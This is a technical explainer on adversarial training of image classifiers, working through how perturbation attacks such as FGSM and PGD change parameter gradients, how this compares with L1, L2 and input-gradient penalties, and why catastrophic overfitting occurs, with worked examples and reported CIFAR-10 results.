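Which effect is larger depends a lot on the length of the weight vector. The residual grows by a factor of at most exp(ε‖w‖₁), which is 2.5 in the first example and 1.2 in the second. If we keep the second example's input and budget but raise the weights to (2, 2), the worst-case input is still (0.1, 0.1). The standard gradient norm is then 0.025, because the model is confident on the clean input, while the adversarial one is 0.057. For the same input and budget, adversarial training can therefore give a smaller gradient than standard training while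 the weights are small and a larger one after they have grown.

The perturbation changes the squared length of the input by nε² − 2εy x·sign(w), where n is the number of features and no weight is zero. If this change is positive, the gradient must grow, because both the input's length and the residual increase. Many linear models also add a constant b, called the bias, to the score. The attack cannot perturb it, so the derivative with respect to b has size s, which is larger than in standard training unless all the weights are zero.

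These comparisons are for single examples. In a mini-batch, adversarial training can also give a nonzero average gradient when the standard gradients cancel. Suppose w = (0.1, −0.1) and the batch contains the input (1, 1) twice, once with each label. The standard gradients are (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to zero. With ε = 0.3, the parts of the adversarial gradients that contain x also cancel, but the shrinking terms are the same for both examples. The average adversarial gradient is therefore (0.154, −0.154), with norm 0.218.

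### Why the added term is not weight decay

Weight decay shrinks weights by adding a penalty on their size to the training loss. With an L1 penalty λ‖w‖₁, the gradient gains λ sign(w), which looks just like the term above. Lasso is linear regression with squared loss and this L1 penalty, while ridge regression penalises the squared L2 norm.

An L1 penalty multiplies sign(w) by a constant λ, whereas adversarial training multiplies it by εs, and s depends on the example. If we multiply the weights by 5, the robust margin of the first example in the table rises from 0.6 to 3, and the shrinking term falls from 0.106 per weight to 0.014. If we multiply the original weights by 10, the term falls to 0.0007. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.106, it would stay at 0.106 in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that adversarial training subtracts the L1 norm from the margin inside the loss, whereas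 an L1 penalty adds the norm to the loss. Once the model is confident enough, the loss flattens out and the adversarial penalty starts to disappear.

The shrinking term fades this way only when the robust margin is positive. With a budget of 0.6, the same example has a robust margin of −0.3, although the model classifies the clean input correctly. Multiplying the weights by 10 makes the robust margin more negative, and the shrinking term rises from 0.34 to 0.57, close to its maximum of ε. For an example that the attack can always push across the decision boundary, adversarial training behaves much like an L1 penalty with λ = ε. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore warn that adversarial training makes underfitting worse.

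"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also compares adversarial training with an L1 penalty on an MNIST network. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network stayed at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve generalisation. One reason the paper gives is that an L1 penalty treats the weight vectors for different classes as if an attacker could fully exploit each one at the same time, but usually no single perturbation lines up with them all.

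A fixed penalty can still lead to the same final weights. Li and colleagues prove this for the exponential loss, exp(−y w·x), when the budget is too large for any linear classifier to be robust on every training example. Here the attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, exp(ε‖w‖*). If C(w) is the average loss on clean inputs, the robust loss is exp(ε‖w‖*) C(w), and its gradient is

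exp(ε‖w‖*) · (∇C(w) + ε C(w) ∇‖w‖*)

The expression in the last brackets is the gradient of the clean loss plus a norm penalty of strength λ = εC(w). This strength changes as the clean loss changes, so a constant penalty strength can match it at the solution but not throughout training.

### Squared loss keeps shrinking the weights

Squared loss behaves differently because it penalises any deviation from the target, including a prediction that is too high. Let r = y − w·x be the prediction error on the clean input. The attack pushes the prediction further from the target, so the robust loss is (|r| + ε‖w‖*)². Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, expands it into three terms, which without his overall factor of one half are

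r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

The last term does not contain r, so the pressure to shrink the weights remains even when the model fits an example perfectly.

Suppose w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and the target is 1.5, which the model predicts exactly. The standard gradient is zero. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the attack can move the prediction to 0.6 or to 2.4. Both give a loss of 0.81, a tie that arises because the original prediction equals the target. The parameter gradients at these two worst-case inputs are (−1.26, −1.44) and (2.34, 0.36). They are more than 90 degrees apart, so a step against either one raises the robust loss. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is about (0.32, −0.65). A step against it shrinks both weights and leaves the prediction at 1.5.

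This shrinking at a perfect fit helps explain a result in Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues' paper. When a linear model has more features than examples, many weight vectors can fit the data exactly. Adversarial training selects the one with the smallest dual norm when the budget is below a certain positive threshold. Lasso and ridge regression approach a minimum-norm solution only as their penalty goes to zero.

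In other settings the methods give similar answers. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues found that L-infinity adversarial training and Lasso produced almost the same coefficients over a range of adversarial budgets and Lasso penalties. Khoury notes that the solutions are not identical in general, because of the middle term in the expansion.

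For an L2 ball, the shrinking part of the gradient is 2(ε² + ε|r|/‖w‖₂)w. The bracketed term acts as the penalty strength, which is constant in ridge regression but here changes during training and never falls below ε². Sabelli (2026) proves a related result for SGD on high-dimensional Gaussian data in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves as it would in standard least squares with a learning rate and an L2 penalty that both adapt during training.

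### When the zero classifier is optimal

Liu and colleagues prove that if the budget ε is large enough, a linear model with three or more classes can do no better than ignore its input (their Theorem 1). With all weights at zero, a model with K classes gives each class the probability 1/K, so its loss is log K for every input and budget. They show that as ε grows, there are fewer directions in which moving the weights away from zero can reduce the loss, until there are none and training produces a constant classifier.

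The budget in their proof depends on the weights and grows without limit as the weights approach zero, so no single value of it works for all weights. A simpler argument shows that the largest norm of any training input does work. If ε is at least this large, the attack can replace each input with the zero vector, where a linear model without a bias gives every class the same score. The robust loss is then at least log K for any weights, and the zero classifier attains this bound.

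If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. With K equally common classes, no classifier can have an average loss below log K on these identical inputs. This also applies to deep networks, though the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is only about 0.03.

With two classes, we can find the smallest ε at which zero weights minimize the average robust loss. Near w = 0, every residual is about one half, so moving from zero to a small weight vector w changes the loss by about ½(ε‖w‖* − w·m), where m is the average of y x over the training set. If ε is at least ‖m‖, measured in the attack's norm, no w makes this change negative. Because the robust loss is convex in w, zero is then the global minimum. When the classes are equally common, ‖m‖ is half the distance between the class means, so an attack with ε = ‖m‖ can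 move both means to the same point.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove a threshold for squared loss that reduces to the same ‖m‖ when the targets are +1 and −1. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) also shows that zero weights become optimal at a finite budget for linear regression on Gaussian data.

The second example in the table, with the single input (1, 1), was close to this threshold, since the budget was 0.9 and ‖m‖ is 1. At a budget of 1.1, the gradient changes sign, from about (−0.05, −0.05) to (0.05, 0.05), and training pushes the weights towards zero.

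With more than one example, the best weights can be finite and nonzero for a range of budgets. Suppose the data have one feature, and y x is 1 for one example and 3 for the other, so ‖m‖ is 2. With a budget of 0.5, the model can classify both examples robustly, and raising the weight always lowers the loss. With a budget of 1.5, the attack can always flip the first example, and the loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.91. With a budget of 2.5, the best weight is zero, even though the attack still cannot flip the second example.

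## Deep networks: the extra term in the gradient

We could differentiate the robust loss exactly for logistic regression because the worst-case input has a formula. Deep networks have no such formula, but when the budget is small, we can approximate the loss as a linear function of the input and derive the term that adversarial training adds to the standard parameter gradient.

### The first-order expansion

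Write g for the input gradient at the clean input. The loss can rise by about ε‖g‖* within the perturbation ball, where ‖g‖* is the dual norm, so

robust loss ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖*

The attack achieves this rise by moving a distance ε along v, the vector of norm one that has the largest inner product with g. For an L-infinity ball v is sign(g), and for an L2 ball it is g/‖g‖₂. Differentiating both terms with respect to the weights gives

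∇θ (robust loss) ≈ ∇θ L(θ, x, y) + ε M v

M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the loss, with one row per weight and one column per input coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which the loss's derivative with respect to one input coordinate changes as one weight changes. The direction v also depends on the weights, but the dual norm is a maximum over a ball, so Danskin's theorem lets us hold v fixed when differentiating.

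Each entry of Mv is the rate at which the slope of the loss along the attack direction changes with one weight. SGD steps against the gradient, so the clean gradient lowers the loss at the training input, and the extra term reduces this slope, making the loss less sensitive to changes in that input.

In logistic regression, the extra term accounts for both the larger residual and the shrinking of the weights. For the earlier example with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, the gradient norm is 0.204 in standard training and 0.377 in adversarial training. The first-order formula gives 0.338 for the adversarial norm.

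### Why one ordinary backward pass is enough

For a WideResNet-34-10 and a CIFAR-10 image, M would have more than 140 billion entries. Adversarial training gets the product Mv without computing M, because the parameter gradient at the perturbed input already contains it:

∇θ L(θ, x + εv, y) = ∇θ L(θ, x, y) + ε M v + terms of order ε²

Backpropagation at the perturbed input computes the left-hand side. Subtracting the clean gradient and dividing by ε would give a finite-difference estimate of Mv, just as (f(1.01) − f(1))/0.01 estimates the slope of f at 1. Adversarial training uses only the sum of the two terms, so it doesn't need to compute Mv separately.

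Suppose the loss is L = (θx)²/2, with one weight and one input coordinate, at θ = 2 and x = 1. The clean parameter gradient is θx² = 2. The input gradient is θ²x = 4, so the attack increases x. The mixed derivative is 2θx = 4. With ε = 0.1, the attack moves x to 1.1, where the exact parameter gradient is 2.42 and the first-order approximation is 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.40. With ε = 1, the exact gradient is 8 and the approximation is 6. The approximation leaves out θε², so making ε ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large.

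With a learning rate of 0.1, a standard step reduces θ to 1.8 and the input gradient from 4 to 3.24. An adversarial step with ε = 1 reduces θ to 1.2 and the input gradient to 1.44.

### Penalising the input gradient directly

Input-gradient regularisation adds ε‖g‖* to the training loss instead of perturbing the input. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed a penalty of this kind in 1991 to improve generalisation. Their method, double backpropagation, computes the input gradient in one backward pass and then differentiates that computation with respect to the weights. Applied to ε‖g‖*, it gives εMv without the terms of order ε², so comparing it with adversarial training shows how much the higher-order terms matter.

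Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues made this comparison in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019). They trained on the average of the clean and perturbed losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. Averaging L with L + ε‖g‖* gives L + (ε/2)‖g‖*, so the matching penalty has weight ε/2 and the parameter gradient contains only half of the extra term.

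They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with various methods and strengths. For each network they measured accuracy, average input-gradient norm, and how often an attack could change the predicted class. When they plotted these against ε, the curves for one-step adversarial training and the matching penalty almost coincided. Training with seven-step PGD gave similar curves.

This is good evidence that first-order effects dominate for small perturbations, but the test attacks could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual budget of 8/255. The measurements are also of trained networks, and two methods can produce similar networks without having the same parameter gradient at every step. During training, the average input-gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, so the flattening did not generalize well.

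Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive a squared penalty by changing the attacker's problem. Their attacker can choose a perturbation v of any size but pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ), so a larger δ allows larger perturbations. Suppose that the curvature of the loss as a function of the input is at most C, and that δ is less than 1/C. Then the attacker's best result, the loss minus the cost, is at most

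L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2)‖g‖*², with λ = δ/(1 − δC)

The penalty's parameter gradient is λ‖g‖* M v. It points in the same direction as the extra term in adversarial training, but its coefficient is λ‖g‖* instead of the budget ε. The penalty therefore flattens the loss less strongly as the input gradient shrinks, whereas ε stays fixed in adversarial training.

Finlay and Oberman also avoid double backpropagation. For the L2 norm, they take a short step of length h along d, the input gradient rescaled to length one, and estimate ‖g‖₂² as ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)². They then hold d fixed and differentiate this estimate with respect to the weights by ordinary backpropagation. The result contains the difference between the parameter gradients at x + hd and x, which is the finite difference that adversarial training uses implicitly. Their method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on their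 CIFAR-10 networks.

One experiment compared a squared L1 penalty with seven-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It used four different attack methods on 1,000 images and counted the most successful attack on each image. The table gives the error rates.

| Training | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 hours |
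| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 hours |

The penalised network does nearly as well as adversarial training under the small attack but is 13 percentage points worse than the best network under the large one. We would expect this if the higher-order terms matter more for larger perturbations. But Finlay and Oberman tried only two penalty strengths, and the penalised network was much more accurate on clean images than the network trained at 8/255. A stronger penalty might have made it more robust but less accurate on clean images.

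Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that penalising the input gradient works much better with smooth activations than with ReLU. A likely reason is that double backpropagation differentiates a ReLU network as if each unit stayed on or off, so it misses the changes in the input gradient that occur when a perturbation switches some units. On ImageNet, a vision transformer trained with the penalty reached 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for the best network trained with three-step PGD, and used 60% of the computation that three-step PGD required.

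### Sensitivity of the scores

The input gradient g can be small even when the network's scores are very sensitive to the input. Let J be the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input. For cross-entropy, g is Jᵀ times the residual. When a prediction is confident and correct, the residual is close to zero, so g is too, even if J is large. The penalty on g then has little effect, although a larger perturbation might still change the prediction.

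*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) relates adversarial training to a penalty on the operator norm of J itself. This norm is the largest change in the scores, under the linear approximation, that a perturbation of norm one can cause. If the perturbation and the change in scores are both measured in the L2 norm, it is the largest singular value of J. The power method finds this value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and Jᵀ and rescaling it, until the vector points in the direction that J stretches most. A multi-step attack performs similar multiplications as it passes forward and backward through the network.

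They prove that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm under three conditions:

- No ReLU unit switches on or off anywhere in the perturbation ball, so the network is exactly linear there.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so each step discards the previous perturbation and keeps only the new direction.
- The attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed scores, measured in an L1, L2 or L-infinity norm, instead of cross-entropy.

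Ordinary adversarial training does not exactly meet any of these conditions. In experiments on CIFAR-10, however, penalizing the largest singular value made networks about as robust as PGD training did. Both methods also made the networks much closer to linear around the test images, over the whole ball used in training. The linear approximation can therefore become more accurate during training, which helps explain why the approximation works for perturbation budgets at which a standard network is far from linear.

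Roth and colleagues also use this result to explain why training with one-step attacks or input-gradient penalties protects poorly against multi-step attacks. A single multiplication by Jᵀ usually does not give the direction that J stretches most.

### What many attack steps add

Each step of a multi-step attack starts where the last one ended, so if the input gradient grows, the next step is larger unless the attack rescales the gradient. In the example L = (θx)²/2 with θ = 2, a step of size α along the raw input gradient multiplies x by 1 + 4α. With α = 0.01, ten steps raise x from 1 to 1.48 and the parameter gradient from 2 to 4.4. Forty steps raise x to 4.8 and the parameter gradient to 46.

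Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training*, argue that this growth gives exponentially more influence to training examples with large gradients. An earlier paper from the same group, *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (Cheng, Xin and colleagues, 2022), sets out a derivation. It makes several simplifying assumptions:

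- The attack does not switch any ReLU units, so the score z is linear in the input.
- The attack follows the raw input gradient, without taking signs or rescaling, and never reaches the edge of the ball.
- It takes infinitely many tiny steps, with a total strength β equal to the step size times the number of steps.
- Only the two highest-scoring classes matter, so the problem reduces to binary classification.

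If we also replace the loss with its second-order approximation, the attack multiplies the residual by e^A, where

A = β p(1 − p) ‖∇x z‖²

and p is the probability of the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided. Adversarial training therefore gives the most extra weight to uncertain examples whose scores are sensitive to the input. The perturbation also changes the input to each layer, which adds a part to the update that grows roughly as e^(2A). This part always makes the score less sensitive to the input.

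Suppose β = 1 and ‖∇x z‖ = 2. The formula multiplies the residual by 1.04 for a confident example with p = 0.99 and by 2.6 for an uncertain one with p = 0.6. If ‖∇x z‖ is 4 instead, the factor for the uncertain example rises to about 47.

The exponential growth cannot continue for long, because the cross-entropy residual cannot exceed one. In the example with p = 0.6 and ‖∇x z‖ = 2, the formula raises the residual from 0.4 to an impossible 1.04. Computing the same attack without the second-order approximation gives about 0.90. The uncertain example still gains far more influence than the confident one, but the formula exaggerates the difference.

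Cheng and colleagues used sixteen small ReLU networks trained on MNIST to test their formula for how the extra term changes the score's sensitivity. The formula's predictions differed from the measured effect by about 10% on average. They also found that a few examples with large values of A mostly determined the average direction of the extra term.

The assumption about the edge of the ball is harder to defend for the usual L-infinity attack. With Mądry and colleagues' settings, a pixel that moves the same way at every step usually reaches its limit. The attack also uses only the signs of the input gradient, so a larger gradient doesn't produce a larger step. The 2022 paper approximates these attacks by rescaling the final perturbation, and finds that this reduces the imbalance between examples. The most influential examples are then those with sensitive scores and intermediate confidence.

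The same analysis suggests that adversarial training increases the influence of the parameter Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A layer multiplies its weights by its input, so a larger perturbation increases the loss's curvature. In our one-weight example, the second derivative with respect to θ is x², which is 1 at the clean input and 4 when ε = 1. With a learning rate of 0.6, a standard step moves θ from 2 to 0.8. An adversarial step moves it from 2 to −2.8, and each later step overshoots by more.

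Cheng and colleagues found that, in two networks trained on MNIST, a weight change of a given size altered the parameter gradient more in adversarial training than in standard training. They do not prove that adversarial training raises the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which determines when gradient descent starts to oscillate.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with one-step attacks fails more suddenly. A network trained with FGSM can be robust for many epochs, then lose almost all of that robustness within one. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020. The network still resists FGSM, so the failure doesn't show up in the training loss.

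Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 through such a collapse on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at a clean image and at a random point in the ball around it, which is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the input gradient at the clean image no longer indicated which way the loss rose elsewhere in the ball.

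A simple loss shows how this distorts the weight update. Suppose that an attacker can move the input a distance t between 0 and 1, and that the loss is a·t(1 − t), where a is a positive weight. The slope at t = 0 is a, so FGSM moves to t = 1, where the loss is zero. The highest loss is a/4, at t = 0.5. The derivative with respect to a is 0.25 at t = 0.5 but zero at t = 1, so FGSM training does nothing to reduce a. A first-order penalty would give a derivative of 1, which is too large but has the right sign.

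The first-order argument assumed that a low loss at the end of the FGSM step means a small slope at the clean input. FGSM training minimizes the loss at that one point, but a curved loss can be low there while the slope at the clean input stays large.

Wong and colleagues added a random starting point to FGSM and suggested that it helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner of the L-infinity ball, as FGSM does. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety inside the ball was not necessary.

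They argue that random starts help because they make the average perturbation shorter, which reduces the error of the linear approximation. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 produces perturbations of about the same length as the random-start method with a budget of 8/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with the shorter step reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with random starts and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. Random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy still fell to zero at 10/255.

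Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment with such a network, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. The noise switched many ReLU units on or off and so changed the input gradient. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

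### GradAlign and its cost

GradAlign, the remedy they propose, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇x L(θ, x, y), ∇x L(θ, x + η, y)))

where η is a random perturbation in the ball. An input-gradient penalty makes the gradient shorter, whereas GradAlign depends only on its direction. It keeps the loss close to linear, so that FGSM continues to find a good approximation of the worst-case input. The extra term in the FGSM parameter gradient then still reduces sensitivity to the input.

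GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested up to 16/255, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. But its penalty depends on input gradients, so computing the penalty's parameter gradient requires double backpropagation, and training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared GradAlign with about twenty other methods, all with the same architecture and training settings. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and training time for some of them. N-FGSM adds more random noise than the earlier random-start method, and LIET removes label information during training. The PGD results are for the version with weight averaging, which the fast methods also used.

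| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time (minutes) | Tiny-ImageNet | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 | 14.9% | 135 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 18.8% | 136 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 | 17.9% | 599 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 | 19.9% | 191 |
| PGD | 50.5% | 117 | 19.8% | 476 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign was slower and less robust than PGD, which defeats the purpose of a fast method. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best robustness on validation images, so the FGSM results do not show how far robustness fell after a collapse.

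### Earlier warnings and adaptive steps

Some one-step perturbations lower the loss, which would be impossible if the linear approximation were exact. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples and finds a few of them before the collapse. It proposes penalizing them during training, which takes little extra computation.

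*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) detects the curvature without double backpropagation. It uses PertAlign, the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step. The attack computes the first gradient, and the weight update can supply the second if its backward pass is extended to the input. In one FGSM run, PertAlign started to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

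They also found that a collapsed network can resist FGSM at some step sizes and fail at others. A network trained at 8/255 was accurate at 6/255 but did badly at 2/255. This resembles the loss a·t(1 − t), which is low at the end of the attack's step and higher partway through.

SORA, their training method, uses the two input gradients to choose the step size. If the loss is quadratic and a trial step of size α multiplies the slope along the attack direction by r, the loss peaks at a step of α/(1 − r). For a·t(1 − t), a trial step of 1 changes the slope from a to −a, so r = −1 and the formula gives 0.5, the true worst case. In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, uses the resulting step size for the next batch, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that size.

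On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM, N-FGSM and the penalty on abnormal examples all stayed below 2%. The other methods used settings from earlier work, but Teymourian and colleagues report that they searched for settings that would make these methods work well on both PathMNIST and standard datasets, and found none. Removing the adaptive step size lowered SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random sampling lowered it only to 45.4%, so matching the step to the curvature seems to matter much more here than varying the perturbations.

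### Why the weight update does not repair the damage

These methods change the attack or the loss, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights. Pan saved checkpoints of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, along with a running average of its weights. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout.

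Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every path, but on the paths to collapsed networks, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value. So the FGSM parameter gradient pushes the weights only weakly along this direction to restore robustness. Similarly, in the loss a·t(1 − t), the derivative with respect to a is zero at the FGSM point for every value of a.

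A nearly flat path explains why training does not undo the collapse, but not why the weights move that way. Pan suggests gradient noise can carry them along directions that barely affect the training loss. But Pan also says the drift has a persistent bias for plain FGSM, the method in these measurements. Resetting the weights to their average did not prevent lasting collapse there. It did with a different one-step method, which penalises differences between the scores on clean and perturbed images. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets, and in none of four runs with them.

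## Are the gradients larger, and why

When adversarial training uses a multi-step attack, the parameter gradient for a single training example usually has a larger norm than in standard training. The norm of the average gradient over a mini-batch is less predictable. With a large perturbation budget, it tends to be smaller than in standard training for the first few epochs and larger at the end of training.

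### Gradients of individual examples

*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2022) has the most direct measurements. It tracks the mean norm of the gradients from individual examples and their variance, which is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the mean gradient. The networks were a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-8, a smaller convolutional network, trained on photographs of house numbers.

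The experiment ran for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75. The mean norm and variance of the parameter gradients were both notably higher in adversarial training than in standard training. After the learning rate dropped, both fell in standard training, as expected when a network settles into a minimum, but in adversarial training both rose, and the variance rose steeply.

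They also trained separate networks with budgets from 0 to 10/255 and averaged the two quantities over all epochs:

| Budget | Mean gradient norm | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 4.25 | 118.1 |
| 2/255 | 5.10 | 118.7 |
| 4/255 | 6.09 | 121.8 |
| 6/255 | 7.73 | 141.7 |
| 8/255 | 10.04 | 185.2 |
| 10/255 | 14.21 | 253.5 |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the mean gradient norm is 2.4 times its value in standard training. Each further 2/255 of budget adds more to the norm than the one before, from 0.85 for the first to 4.17 for the last. Since only the budget differed between these runs, this is good evidence that a larger budget causes larger gradients. It doesn't show how, because the networks also end up with different weights.

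### Gradients of mini-batches

Liu and colleagues tracked the norm of the mini-batch gradient over the first and last 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a large adversarial budget, the early gradients were small, the weights stayed close to their starting values, and the robust error on the training set fell slowly. With a small budget, the early gradients were larger and the network learned faster. At the end of training the order was reversed, and the gradient was almost zero in standard training and increased with the budget. They saw the same pattern on MNIST and proved a bound on how often large gradients can occur late in training.

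The late measurements agree with those of Dabouei and colleagues. The early ones seem to conflict, but they cover only 2,000 updates, or about five epochs with mini-batches of 128. Five epochs have little effect on an average over a hundred or more.

The two papers also measured different things. If a mini-batch consists of B independently drawn examples, the expected squared norm of its gradient is

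‖mean gradient‖² + variance / B

Suppose the weights are at a stationary point, where the mean gradient over the training set is zero. With B = 128 and the variances in the table, a typical mini-batch gradient would have a norm of 0.96 in standard training and 1.20 in adversarial training at 8/255. These mini-batch gradients differ by a factor of only 1.25, although the individual gradients differ by a factor of 2.4. A mini-batch gradient can therefore stay away from zero even when the mean gradient is zero. Liu and colleagues take such mini-batch gradients as a sign that the network is still bouncing around at the end of training, but sampling noise alone could produce them.

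### Why the early mini-batch gradients are small

An attack can shrink the average gradient while hardly changing the individual ones. Suppose a linear classifier has two features, where the first is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and the second is 3 or −3 at random. With weights of (0.01, 0), every residual is about one half, so each example's gradient has a norm of about 1.52. The second feature's contributions cancel out in the average gradient, so its norm is only 0.25.

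An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.4 shrinks the first feature to 0.1 or −0.1. It doesn't change the second feature, which has zero weight and so does not affect the loss. The individual gradients still have a norm of about 1.50, but the norm of their average falls to 0.05 because the attack has removed most of the component they shared.

Something similar can happen in a deep network that has not yet learned to tell the classes apart. If it gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image, the residual has length 0.95 on every example, but the residuals average to zero over a batch with equally many images of each class. If the last layer receives nearly the same activations for every image, the per-example gradients of its weights cancel almost completely in the batch average.

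Liu and colleagues did not measure individual gradients, so their results cannot show how much of the early effect is due to cancellation. Another possible cause they suggest is dead neurons, which are ReLU units that output zero for every input. Adversarial training favours dead neurons because a perturbation cannot change their output. If every unit in a layer is dead, no gradient reaches the earlier layers and the network's output is constant. This mostly happens in narrow networks trained with a large perturbation budget.

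*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) gives a theoretical explanation. Mean-field theory treats the weights of a very wide network as random draws and calculates how signals grow or shrink, on average, from layer to layer. In a network without shortcut connections, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by a factor proportional to the variance of the weights. A good initialisation sets this factor to 1.

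Kumano and colleagues prove that adversarial training steadily lowers the weight variance early on. The variance falls faster with a larger perturbation budget and more slowly in a wider network. If the factor by which each layer multiplies the squared gradient drops to 0.9 in a 20-layer network, the squared gradient reaches the first layer at 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original size, and the gradient itself at about 35%. In their MNIST experiments with a budget of 0.3, adversarial training failed for a 20-layer network with 256 units per layer but worked with 512. Standard training reached high accuracy at every depth and width they tried.

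A shortcut connection adds 1 to the factor, so the factor can't fall below 1. Kumano and colleagues conclude that networks with shortcuts remain trainable. ResNet-18 has shortcuts, so this theory does not explain the small early gradients that Liu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

The same theory suggests why the gradients might be unstable. In a network without shortcuts, its bound on the adversarial part of the loss grows with the weight variance raised to half the number of layers. With 20 layers, a 10% increase in the variance multiplies this bound by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, whereas an L2 penalty on the weights would rise by 10%. Kumano and colleagues find that gradients are less stable with adversarial training than with an L2 penalty. But their analysis covers only the early stage of training, and their adversarial loss measures how far the network's outputs move under attack, not the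 cross-entropy at the perturbed input.

### The residual

The residual scales the gradient of every layer, and its effect is easiest to see in the last one. There, the derivative of the class scores with respect to the weights consists simply of the layer's input activations a. The gradient is a matrix with entries (pᵢ − yᵢ)aⱼ, and its norm is the length of the residual times the length of a:

‖gradient of the last layer‖ = ‖p − y‖₂ · ‖a‖₂

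Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and gives one other class the remaining 0.05. The residual is (−0.05, 0.05), with length 0.071. If the attack lowers the correct class to 0.40 and raises the other to 0.60, the residual becomes (−0.60, 0.60), with length 0.849, which is 12 times as long. The last layer's gradient also becomes 12 times as long if the activations keep their length. If the attack shortens the activations by a quarter, the gradient is still 9 times as long.

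The residual's length is at most √2, or about 1.41, so a residual that is already 0.849 can grow by a factor of only 1.7. The largest relative increases therefore come from images that the network classifies confidently when clean and misclassifies under attack.

The last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has only about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. In the other layers, the derivative of the scores is much harder to predict, so a larger residual makes a larger gradient likely but not certain.

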